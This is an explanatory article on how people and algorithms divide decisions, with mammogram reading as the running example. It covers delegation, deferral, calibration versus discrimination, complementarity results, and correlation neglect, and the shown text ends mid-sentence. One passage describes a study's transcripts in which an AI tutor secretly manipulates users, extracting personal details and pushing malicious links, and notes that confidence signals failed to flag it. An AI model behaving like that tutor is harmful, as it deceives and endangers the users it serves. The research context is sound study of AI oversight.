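# How people and algorithms divide decisions: domain knowledge, self-knowledge and the handling of disagreement

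## What does it mean to divide decisions between people and machines?

Some decisions can be made by either a person or an algorithm. Dividing them means settling who handles each one and whose answer is final. Engineering psychologists have studied this problem as function allocation since the mid-twentieth century. Information systems researchers call it delegation, computer scientists write about "learning to defer", and researchers in a newer literature use the term human-AI teaming. The settings include cockpits, cancer screening, bail hearings and software projects that use AI agents.

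Suppose a hospital has a radiologist and a model that can each read mammograms, the breast X-rays doctors use to look for early cancer. Each reading ends in a decision about whether to call the woman back for more tests. The hospital could give every scan to the model alone or to the radiologist alone. If it uses both, they form a mixed team, which means at least one person and one algorithm that share responsibility for a set of decisions.

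The most familiar way to share a decision is *advice*. The model gives its reading of a scan, and the radiologist looks at both the scan and the reading before deciding. If she rejects the model's recommendation, she makes an *override*. The radiologist can also advise the model, in which case her impression becomes another input to it.

*Delegation* goes further. The radiologist hands a scan to the model, and the model's answer is used as the decision. She has to judge whether the model would read the scan better than she would before she sees its answer. In *deferral* (some studies say "inversion"), the model makes this choice instead. It processes the scans first and passes some of them to the radiologist, ideally the ones it would get wrong.

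The hospital could also have both of them read every scan without seeing each other's answer. It would accept the answer when they agree and use a tie-break when they differ, such as a third reader or a rule that the more confident answer wins. The choice of tie-break can matter as much as the quality of the readers.

These arrangements require different amounts of work from the radiologist. Advice and parallel reading take up her time on every scan, while deferral saves her from reading the scans the model handles. Delegation saves her less time than it seems to, because she has to look at each scan at least briefly to decide whether to hand it to the model.

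### Tasks, cases and roles

Public argument about automation is mostly about whole tasks, such as whether AI will read mammograms. Lubars and Tan (2019) also studied whole tasks in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They asked American crowdworkers how much AI involvement they would want in each of 100 tasks, on a four-step scale: the person alone, the person leading with AI help, the AI leading with human help, and the AI alone. Most answers clustered on a person leading with AI help, and no task had an average answer that amounted to full automation. However, each task drew only about five answers in each of two versions of the survey, and people disagreed widely about the same task ("cleaning your house" was among the most contentious). The answers also predate the spread of chatbots, and they record what people wanted, which may differ from what would have worked best.

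A hospital that picks one of those four steps still has to decide who reads each scan. Each scan is a *case*, meaning a single decision. The radiologist may be the better reader overall while the model is better on some recognisable kind of scan, and dividing the work by whole tasks loses the model's advantage on those scans.

Cases can be divided by a standing rule or by a new choice each time. Under a rule such as "The model reads all routine scans of women over sixty", someone has fixed each party's role in advance. A radiologist who sorts scans one by one makes a new choice for each. A standing rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to check. Choosing case by case can use whatever is visible in the particular scan, but how well it works depends on the chooser's judgment.

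There is a choice about who decides only where either the person or the machine could do the work. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers by team structure. It separates functional roles, where expertise fixes who does what, from divisional roles, where each member takes a part of the work but could do any of it. A radiologist and a model have divisional roles in reading scans but functional roles in telling a patient the result. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, points out that teams tend to set roles at the start and then keep revising them as they work.

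Doing the work is also different from having authority over the result. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, draw this distinction for research teams, where an AI agent acting as critic may find a flaw but have no power to stop the experiment. They add that formal authority can differ from effective influence. A model that only chooses which scans appear at the top of a radiologist's list has no authority over any diagnosis, but it can influence many of them. In their account, human sign-off is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation.

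### From Fitts's list to delegation

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air traffic control system. One chapter contained a list of 11 statements about what people and machines each do better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. Fitts and his co-authors credited people with six advantages:

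- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

They credited machines with five:

- responding fast and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- doing repetitive, routine work
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
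- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many things at once

Read literally, the list is a method for assigning each function of a system to whichever party does it better. But Fitts and his co-authors were careful to write of "present-day machines", and they warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". That warning has held up better than the list, which credits people with long-term storage and the perception of patterns. Machines are now clearly better at storage, and mammogram models are built to perceive patterns.

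Another weakness, which matters more for mixed teams, is that the list has no place for a function that people and machines can do about equally well. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer William Rouse, who asked in 1994 why designers should give a task strictly to one performer when either could often do it acceptably. That question led engineers to distinguish static allocation, which designers fix in advance, from dynamic allocation, which shifts while the system runs. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a theory of which functions end up automated, and think it captures the main regularity, which is that a function tends to go to the machine when the machine performs it better. This is plausible as a description of automation in general, but it does not help designers decide how to divide the work on a particular mammogram.

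The next step was to stop treating automation as all or nothing. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels, from full human control to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four kinds of function, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. In the hospital, a machine might take the image, a model might mark every suspicious spot with no human help, the radiologist might decide on the recall, and software might send the letter. A single automation level for the whole clinic would hide most of these differences. A single scale also suggests that people must lose whatever control the machine gains. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman,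 cited by Zheng and colleagues, disputes this and argues that high automation and high human control can go together.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the use of Fitts-style lists, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at". Such lists rest on the assumption of substitution, which is that a machine can take over one part of the work without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of "who does what", they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

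The mammograms show how this could happen. Once the model takes the plainly normal scans, the radiologist reads only the doubtful ones. She works at a different pace, sees cancer more often and gets less practice at recognising normal scans, so her accuracy from before the model arrived may no longer hold. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace a similar worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. They also describe a study of operating rooms where a new monitoring system for heart surgery created work that a comparison of human and machine strengths would not have listed. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and arrange the windows to get what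 the staff came to call the "normal" screen.

The objection is strong against a list that someone draws up once and never revises. But somebody or something must still read each scan, so the question of who does what remains. The objection does imply that a person's performance on her share of the cases should be measured while she is working with the machine.

In 2021 Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping, who study information systems, argued that some software is no longer a passive tool, because it can accept responsibility for a task and in some cases pass it on. *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (Svensson and Keller, 2024) describes Baird and Maruping's framework, in which a delegator hands a task to a proxy. Either the person or the software can take either role, so the framework treats a person delegating to software and software deferring to a person as the same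 act in opposite directions. The delegator appraises what the proxy can do, transfers rights and responsibilities (by simple handover or after negotiation), and then coordinates the work, for instance by monitoring progress. The outcome informs the next appraisal.

Svensson and Keller found that delegation was more one-sided in practice. They interviewed 17 students on a Swedish information-systems course who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. All delegation went from student to machine, and only the students made recurring appraisals of the other party. The chatbots contributed to coordination only through a few requests for clarification. The study covered one class using early chatbots that were designed to wait for a prompt, so it is weak evidence about what later agents can do. It does show that a framework may allow a direction of delegation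 that nobody in a given workplace uses.

### Knowing the subject and knowing one's limits

*Domain knowledge* is what a party knows about the subject of the decision. The radiologist's includes what tumours look like and perhaps what this patient's last scan showed, and the model's is what it learned from its training images. *Metaknowledge*, or self-knowledge, is a party's knowledge of which cases it will get right and which wrong. A party can be strong in one and weak in the other. An excellent radiologist may have no idea which of her readings are wrong, and a mediocre one may know exactly when to ask for help.

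Dividing work case by case depends on both domain knowledge and metaknowledge, which is knowledge of one's own abilities. Andreas Fügener and colleagues, who ran a series of delegation experiments, name three conditions for it to succeed. The person and the machine must have complementary skills, someone must recognise where those skills complement each other, and someone must delegate the work accordingly. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) repeats these conditions. Domain knowledge supplies the complementary skills. Recognising where they complement each other takes metaknowledge and some idea of what the other party is good at.

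Stated confidence reflects metaknowledge and can be judged on its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 50% on average.

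In a hypothetical example, three readers each read ten scans and get seven right. Reader A states 70% confidence every time. This matches A's accuracy, so A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. Reader B states 99% on the seven right answers and 90% on the three wrong ones. B is badly overconfident, but B's confidence is always higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Reader C states 100% on five answers, all of which are right, and 40% on the other five, two of which are right.

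Now suppose the readers have a model that is right on 80% of all scans and on 80% of the scans they give it. Each reader hands over every scan on which their own confidence is below 80%.

| Reader | Calibration | Discrimination | Scans handed over | Right answers expected out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | perfect | 50% | 10 | 8 |
| B | poor | 100% | 0 | 7 |
| C | perfect | 86% | 5 | 9 |

A hands every decision to the model, so the team does exactly as well as the model alone. B is 90% confident even in their worst answers and therefore keeps every decision, so the team gains nothing from the model. Only C divides the decisions in a way that helps the team.

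B's problem can be fixed, however. Anyone with a record of B's past answers could move the cut-off from 80% to 95%. B would then hand over only the three wrong answers, and the expected score would rise to 9.4, the highest of all. No cut-off can fix A's problem, because A's ten confidence figures are identical. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for dividing up cases, and a study that reports only that people or models are well calibrated leaves out what a delegator most needs to know.

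### Who knows what

People who work together for a long time also learn what each other knows. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called the result transactive memory. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) summarises the idea by saying that neither partner in a close pair holds all the information, but each learns which of them has it. Wegner used ideas from the design of computer networks to describe how people maintain this shared memory. They update a directory of who knows what, allocate new information to the person it suits, and use the directory to plan how to retrieve information later. Two radiologists who share an office do this without thinking. One knows that the other is good at reading scans of dense breast tissue, sends her those scans, and notices if her readings get worse.

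A machine partner does only part of what such an arrangement requires. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who used generative AI at work, most of them daily or almost daily. The users had formed a view of what the AI was good for. They tended to trust it with text whose content they had already checked, but they did not trust it for facts they could not vouch for themselves. The AI took account of a user's expertise only temporarily and rarely took the initiative, so the users did nearly all the coordinating. It also lacked what psychologists call metamemory, a record of what one knows and doesn't know. One user complained that "it always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

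Fourteen interviews, averaging about half an hour, give only impressions of particular products. Part of the gap also depends on design, since a developer can have a chatbot keep notes about its user between sessions. But notes about preferences and projects are much less than a directory. To be as useful as the colleague in the next chair, the mammogram model would need a record of which scans this particular radiologist tends to misread, and would have to update it as she improved or grew tired.

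Working with a machine may also affect how well people know what their colleagues know. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, assumes that colleagues keep track of who knows what by asking each other questions. Developers who ask an AI system instead may get a good answer but gradually lose track of which colleague would have known. The study bases its model on this reasoning but does not measure the loss. If this reasoning is right, a team could handle individual cases better while its members become worse at knowing whom to ask when the machine fails.

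## When can a mixed team beat its better member?

A hospital could give every scan to either the radiologist or the mammogram model, whichever is more accurate. Sharing the work raises accuracy further only if the team does better than both the radiologist alone and the model alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. It is harder to achieve than an improvement in the person's own work. A weak reader who gets a strong model's advice will usually improve, but she may still do worse than the model alone.

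The three conditions that Fügener and colleagues set for delegation apply to any mixed team. The person and the machine must make mistakes on different cases, someone or some rule must identify those cases before anyone knows the right answer, and people must then carry out the resulting allocation.

People often fail to carry out the allocation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one game an AI adviser proposed trades, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own proposal, and in a third the player could hand the trading to an AI delegate. The same language model ran all three, and in every game its proposals created more joint gain than the players' own. But players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored those proposals, and groups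 gained significantly only when they had the delegate. Yet 44% of players liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate. Bypassing the person lost little in this game because the AI was the stronger player, but where the person has something to add, it would also remove their corrections.

### Rescued and spoiled cases

Suppose the radiologist and the model each read the same 100 scans. The model is right on 80, she is right on 70, and both are right on 60.

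| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Model wrong** | 10 | 10 |

If every scan went to whichever of them would read it correctly, the team would get 90 right, because both would misread the other ten.

Now let the model decide everything, which gives 80 right answers, and start handing scans to the radiologist. A scan that both would read correctly, or both incorrectly, leaves the total unchanged. A scan that only she reads correctly adds one, so call it rescued. A scan that only the model reads correctly takes one away, so call it spoiled. Therefore:

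team's right answers = model's right answers + cases rescued − cases spoiled

If the hospital gives her 20 scans at random, she should rescue 2 (10%) and spoil 4 (20%). The team should then get 78, which is worse than the model alone. If someone chooses the 20 scans well, she might rescue 8 and spoil 2, and the team would get 86.

Her skill can be the same in both arrangements. If she and the model are both right on 6 of the remaining 10 scans in the well-chosen batch and both wrong on 4, she gets 14 of the 20 right, which is her usual 70%, while the model would have got only 8. The batch is well chosen because the model is unusually weak on these scans and she is not.

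Knowing only where the two disagree does not help the team beat the model. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is right, which here happens on 30 scans. The model is right on 20 of those, so without further information the best choice is to side with the model, and the score stays at 80. If the radiologist had the last word on all 30, she would correct 10 of the model's errors but overturn 20 of its right answers, bringing the team down to her own score of 70.

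The most a team can get right depends on how much its members' correct answers overlap. If one member reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and the other reads 70, both could be right on anywhere from 50 to 70 of them. At an overlap of 70, the less accurate one is right only where the other is too, so even perfect allocation gets only 80 scans right. With an overlap of 50, perfect allocation gets all 100 right. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be 56 and the maximum 94. Sharing the same information tends to increase the overlap and lower the maximum, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives how the range of machine ability in which a team can beat its better member narrows as the overlap grows.

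Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no rule for choosing between the members' answers can do better than taking the better answer in each case. To do better than that, a team must produce an answer that neither member gave. This is possible when the team estimates a quantity. If a radiologist measures a tumour at 14 millimetres, a model measures it at 10, and the true size is 12, their average is exactly right although both were wrong. It isn't possible with yes-or-no decisions. Ferrario shows that if each party gives a probability of cancer and the team settles on one between the two, then under the usual ways of scoring it can't do better than taking the better probability each time.

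### When complementarity is impossible

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out what must be true of the person's and the algorithm's errors for the team to beat its better member. They sort cases into kinds, and the person and the algorithm each have a fixed average error on each kind. The team's error on each kind lies between those two, depending on how much weight the person's judgement gets.

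Their simplest impossibility result is that no team can achieve complementarity if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. Suppose the algorithm's error is never higher than the person's. The team's error on each kind of case lies between the two, so it is never lower than the algorithm's. The team's average error therefore can't be lower than the algorithm's either, though the team may do much better than the person would alone.

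The result assumes that errors do not cancel, although they did in the tumour measurement. It also depends on how finely one sorts the cases. A model could beat the radiologist on scans of dense breast tissue as a group and still lose to her on dense-breast scans from women who have had surgery. A team that identifies those scans and gives them to her could do better than either member alone.

A mixed team can beat its better member only if the members have different strengths, but different strengths do not guarantee that it will. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with three scenarios in which doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. In all three, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are of one kind and half of another.

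| Scenario | Doctors' error (kind 1, kind 2) | Algorithm's error (kind 1, kind 2) | Weight on the doctor (kind 1, kind 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In scenario 1, the doctors trust themselves on the patients they grade badly and the algorithm on the patients it grades badly, and the team does worse than either party. In scenario 2, they tend to trust whichever party grades a patient better, but the team still does slightly worse than the algorithm. Scenario 3 keeps the same pattern of trust and the same average accuracy for each party, but each party's accuracy varies more from patient to patient, and the team does better than both.

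The general condition can be read off one equation. Write A for the algorithm's average error, H for the person's, a and h for their errors on a given kind of case, and w for the weight on the person. Then:

team's error = A + (H − A) × average of w − covariance of w with (a − h)

The middle term is the loss from giving any weight to a party that is worse on average. The covariance measures how far the person's weight rises on the cases where the algorithm does badly compared with her. Complementarity requires the covariance to exceed the loss. The loss is 0.125 in both scenarios 2 and 3, but the covariance is 0.10 in scenario 2 and 0.175 in scenario 3, so only scenario 3 achieves complementarity. This is the rescue-and-spoil calculation with degrees of error in place of right and wrong answers. A fixed weight, such as always counting the doctor for a third, can never produce complementarity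 under these assumptions, because the covariance is zero when w doesn't vary.

A team can beat its better member even when the human and the algorithm find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues construct an example in which a doctor and an algorithm both do worse on the same kind of patient, perhaps because the images are blurred. The team still does better than either alone because the doctor's performance falls much further than the algorithm's.

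They also prove that complementarity cannot benefit everyone. If every kind of patient did better with the team than with the doctor alone, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every kind, and then the team could not beat the algorithm. So when the team does beat the algorithm, there must be some kind of patient that the doctor handles better. Those patients never do better with the team than with the doctor alone, and they do worse whenever the algorithm gets any weight in their case. In scenario 3, the error for the second kind of patient rises from the doctor's 0.35 to 0.46. If the kinds line up with race or sex, the average error falls while the error for one group rises.

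### What experiments found up to 2023

In laboratory experiments, teams of a person and an AI have mostly failed to beat their better member. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the team did worse than its better member by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) and better than the person alone by 0.64.

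The average combines opposite results, depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from one research group show this difference with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

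Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result does require some such judgment, since people who followed advice at random would have scored between 73% and 81%. With hotel reviews, there may have been little to judge. A person who is right 55% of the time on a genuine-or-fake question is barely better than chance and can correct few of the AI's mistakes. The pooled figures don't show whether people lacked useful knowledge or had it and misjudged when to use it.

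The meta-analysis also mainly covers advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those three averaged a gain of 0.22, but the estimate rests on four effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. There is therefore very little evidence here on whether delegation beats the better member.

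About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options, which showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which people created something open-ended, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the team's result. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

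*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analyses all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, attributes the poor average result to the design of the experiments. It argues that most of them did too little to help people learn. This is plausible, because people can't know where a machine is weak without having seen it fail. The meta-analysis also covers only studies found by mid-2023, so its figures come from machines that later models have long surpassed. If the split by relative skill still holds, adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks as machines improve.

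### A test with a newer model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent and much broader test, in which the machine clearly outperformed the people. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including long stories with comprehension questions, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, fact-finding questions and 306 transcripts to be judged for whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 online workers also answered, three to five per item, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

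The researchers dropped one set of 300 questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to adjust the confidence ratings and choose cut-offs, and kept 952 items for the test. There the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. Four rules decided whose answer to use:

- **One threshold:** the model's answer stands if its confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise the people's answer does.
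- **Two thresholds:** the people's answer stands only if they are confident enough and the model is unsure enough.
- **Threshold and comparison:** the people's answer stands only if the model falls below its cut-off and is also no more confident than they are.
- **Comparison alone:** the more confident party's answer stands. Xu and colleagues tried this rule on the hardest items only.

The second and third rules scored highest on the full test, at 69.3%. That is a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four of the 952 items. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect that small only about one time in twenty, so the gain can't be distinguished from zero. Between 93% and 99% of items stayed with the model, depending on the rule and condition.

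Perfect allocation would have raised accuracy further, to about 78%, because the people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. The people and the model differed modestly in which items they got wrong, but confidence did not indicate which items these were.

Handing people the questions on which a model is least confident may not help, because people can find the same questions hard. Xu and colleagues selected roughly the tenth of items from each source on which the model was least confident, which left 122 items in the test. The model was right on 46 of these, the people on 43, and at least one of the two on 65. Giving the whole batch to the people would thus have corrected 19 of the model's errors but introduced 22 new ones. A deferral rule needs to find the narrower set of questions on which the person is better than the model.

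Combining people and the model failed on the suspicious-assistant transcripts for a different reason. These transcripts were among the most promising cases for a team, because people and the model often erred on different ones. In one set, where an AI tutor was secretly trying to manipulate its user, people caught attempts to coax out personal information and the model caught dubious links. But the model's confidence there was uninformative. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing it, and none had a discrimination much above 50%, which is chance level. Recalibrating such a signal doesn't help, just as no cut-off could help the reader who stated 70% on every scan.

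The kind of question might be a better guide than confidence to whose answer to use. Among the fact-finding questions, all 12 that only the people got right needed a single look-up, while those that only the model got right required chaining several facts together. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after seeing the results, and in only a small number of questions, so the patterns need testing on new questions before anyone relies on them.

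They also tried to make people more accurate on the low-confidence items by showing them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation (*top-2 assistance*). Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on items the model had answered correctly, where it was least useful. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items, but by only 5.3 points on items the model had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. On the items it had got wrong, participants chose one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time. They had become more accurate largely by agreeing with the model more, which does not correct its errors.

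In *subtask delegation*, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, passed those on which its confidence was below 80% to a person, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked for questions made of separate look-ups, where accuracy reached 55%, against 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model alone. On graduate-level science, accuracy was only 8%, against 50% for unaided people, because those problems require holding many constraints in mind at once. The method got every item wrong on the suspicious-assistant transcripts. In one, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model split the item into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor had a hidden motive. These comparisons rest on between 4 and 46 items per source, so only the large differences are informative.

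Neither method improved on the plain rules. On the full test, top-2 assistance with the best rule also reached 69.3%, and subtask delegation reached 69.2%. On the 122 hard items, all three combinations beat both people and machine in a statistical model of individual answers, but the advantage was not significant for majority answers.

The people in this study were not specialists. A chemist would correctly answer more of the chemistry questions that the model gets wrong than an online fact-checker would, and a radiologist contributes much more to reading a mammogram than a passer-by would. The study is therefore good evidence that laypeople add little to a language model when confidence decides who answers, but weak evidence about experts.

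### Is beating the better member the right test?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity is too narrow a standard for judging a mixed team. One objection is that it only compares the team with its own members. A team that is right 40% of the time passes if its members are right 35% and 30% of the time. A team whose machine never errs cannot pass, even if the person accepts all the machine's answers and the team is therefore always right.

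Complementarity can also be measured only once the right answers are known. A radiologist can't use it to decide whose reading to trust on the scan in front of her, and last year's result may no longer hold after a software update. Few organisations have measured it at all. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that many overestimate how well their existing systems work, and the article recommends randomised comparisons of the person, the machine and the combination.

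There are two further objections to the measure. It covers accuracy but not fairness, accountability or the other things a hospital has to care about. It also treats all gains alike, regardless of their size or the work they take. In the 100-scan example, a radiologist who reads every scan and lifts the team from 80 correct answers to 81 has achieved complementarity, but it took 100 readings to get one more answer right. Reading only the 20 well-chosen scans gave 86 correct answers.

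Accuracy can mislead when some errors are worse than others, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. Suppose that in 100 cases the model misses 5 cancers and raises 15 false alarms, while the team misses 2 cancers and raises 20 false alarms. The team is less accurate, with 78 cases right against the model's 80. But if a missed cancer does as much harm as ten false alarms, the model's errors do as much harm as 65 false alarms, and the team's as much as 40. One can define complementarity by total harm instead of the number of errors, and Donahue and colleagues' equation works for either, but the experiments have mostly reported plain accuracy.

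Ferrario, Facchini and Durán would treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a person and a machine form a reliable process. They would weigh it alongside the size and stability of the gain, the resources it takes, and how the team is trained and monitored. Ferrario's separate mathematical paper instead holds teams to a stricter standard, the score they would get if each case went to the member more likely to get it right. A team that scores 81 does poorly by that standard because it has missed nine of the ten cases in which the weaker member could have corrected the better one.

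The relevant comparison depends on what the hospital is allowed to do. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, the hospital can't use the model alone, so a team only has to beat the radiologist's own 70. Even the team that received 20 scans at random clearly improves on that, with 78. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison for settings where full automation is ruled out, and the experiments they pooled show a gain of 0.64 over the person alone. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they also found signs that journals had favoured positive results of this type.

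## What does a person's domain knowledge add to the machine's?

To correct a machine, even an expert needs knowledge that the machine lacks. Suppose one radiologist reads mammograms almost as well as the model does and relies on the same features of the image. She will catch few of the model's mistakes, because the scans she reads correctly will mostly be ones it also reads correctly. A second radiologist reads images less well but knows from the patient's file that she had surgery on that breast last year. Scar tissue can look like a tumour, and a model that uses only the image cannot account for the operation. The second radiologist may therefore be the more useful partner.

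### What one opinion adds to another

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Saurabh Amin and colleagues make this distinction precise. They measure information by how much it can improve a decision. A decision's expected loss is the average penalty for its mistakes. The information's value, v, is the expected loss of the best decision someone could make knowing nothing about the particular case, minus the expected loss of the best decision she could make after seeing the information. This value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what she has seen.

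Write H for what the person knows and A for the machine's output. The *marginal value* of the machine's output is what it adds for someone who already knows H:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Here v(A,H) is the value of having both the machine and the person. The person adds v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A) to the machine. The first radiologist has a high value alone, v(H), but the value she adds to the machine, v(H|A), is close to zero.

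The marginal value of information can also be larger than its value on its own. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of the people who don't, and they make their mistakes independently. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease. The doctor and the machine each flag 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so a person flagged by either one alone has only about a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. But both flag the same 49 sick people and only about 10 of the same healthy people, so a person flagged by both has an 83% chance. Each opinion alone is almost useless for deciding whom to treat, and testing the doctor and the machine separately would not reveal how valuable they are together.

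These values assume that people use information as well as possible. Amin and colleagues therefore subtract a *behavioural penalty*, which measures how far a person's actual decisions fall short of the best ones she could make with both sources:

gain from assistance = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the machine's advice leaves the person worse off than she would be without it, even when it contains new information.

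### Counting the same evidence twice

The penalty they examine most closely comes from *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist and a model are each judging whether a patient has a tumour, starting from even odds. Both detect a shadow that is four times as likely to appear when there is a tumour as when there isn't. The shadow's likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The radiologist also knows the patient's history, which points away from a tumour with a ratio of 1/3. The model detects a faint texture that she can't see, which also points away, with a ratio of 1/2. Given the true diagnosis, the three pieces of evidence are independent.

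| | Calculation | Odds of a tumour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4 × 1/3 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Model alone | 4 × 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Each piece of evidence counted once | 4 × 1/3 × 1/2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| The two opinions multiplied | 4/3 × 2 | 8 to 3 | 73% |

The radiologist becomes more confident when she sees that the model agrees with her. Her estimate rises to 73% when it should have fallen to 40%, because she has counted the shadow twice. Each had evidence against a tumour that the other lacked, but neither had enough to outweigh the shadow. A rule for choosing between their answers could not have helped, because both answers were "probably a tumour", so someone had to combine the evidence behind them to reach the right conclusion.

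Dividing the final odds by 4 would correct for counting the shadow twice and bring the estimate back to 40%. But the radiologist can do this only if she knows how much the shadow contributed to the model's estimate, and she can't work that out from the 67% alone.

She could also trust the model less. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a November 2026 news release about the same research, reports that some under-trust can offset correlation neglect. In the example it helps only a little. If the radiologist gives the model's opinion half its usual weight, by taking the square root of its odds, she arrives at 65%. If she ignores the model's opinion, she returns to 57%. She can't reach 40% by discounting, because the model's overall opinion points towards a tumour and only its private evidence points away.

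### How overlap changes the best arrangement

The damage depends on *information overlap*, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. Amin and colleagues treat information as many small cues, each a noisy measurement of the truth. If the machine uses 20 cues and the radiologist already has 9 of them, the overlap is 45%. In their model, the person estimates a quantity, such as a tumour's size, and the loss is the squared error. She knows how reliable she and the machine each are, but ignores the overlap completely.

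Their formulas show what happens when the machine is exactly as well informed as the person. The figures below also assume that background knowledge, such as the usual size of these tumours, is as informative as what the person or the machine learns from the case. Each figure is a percentage of the person's average squared error when she works alone.

| Overlap | Largest possible reduction in error | Lost through double counting | Net effect of showing her the machine's estimate |
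|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 3% | 13% less error |
| 67% | 9% | 5% | 4% less error |
| 85% | 4% | 8% | 4% more error |

More overlap hurts in two ways, since the machine has less to tell her and she has more to count twice.

Amin and colleagues then hold the overlap fixed and let the machine improve, which produces three patterns:

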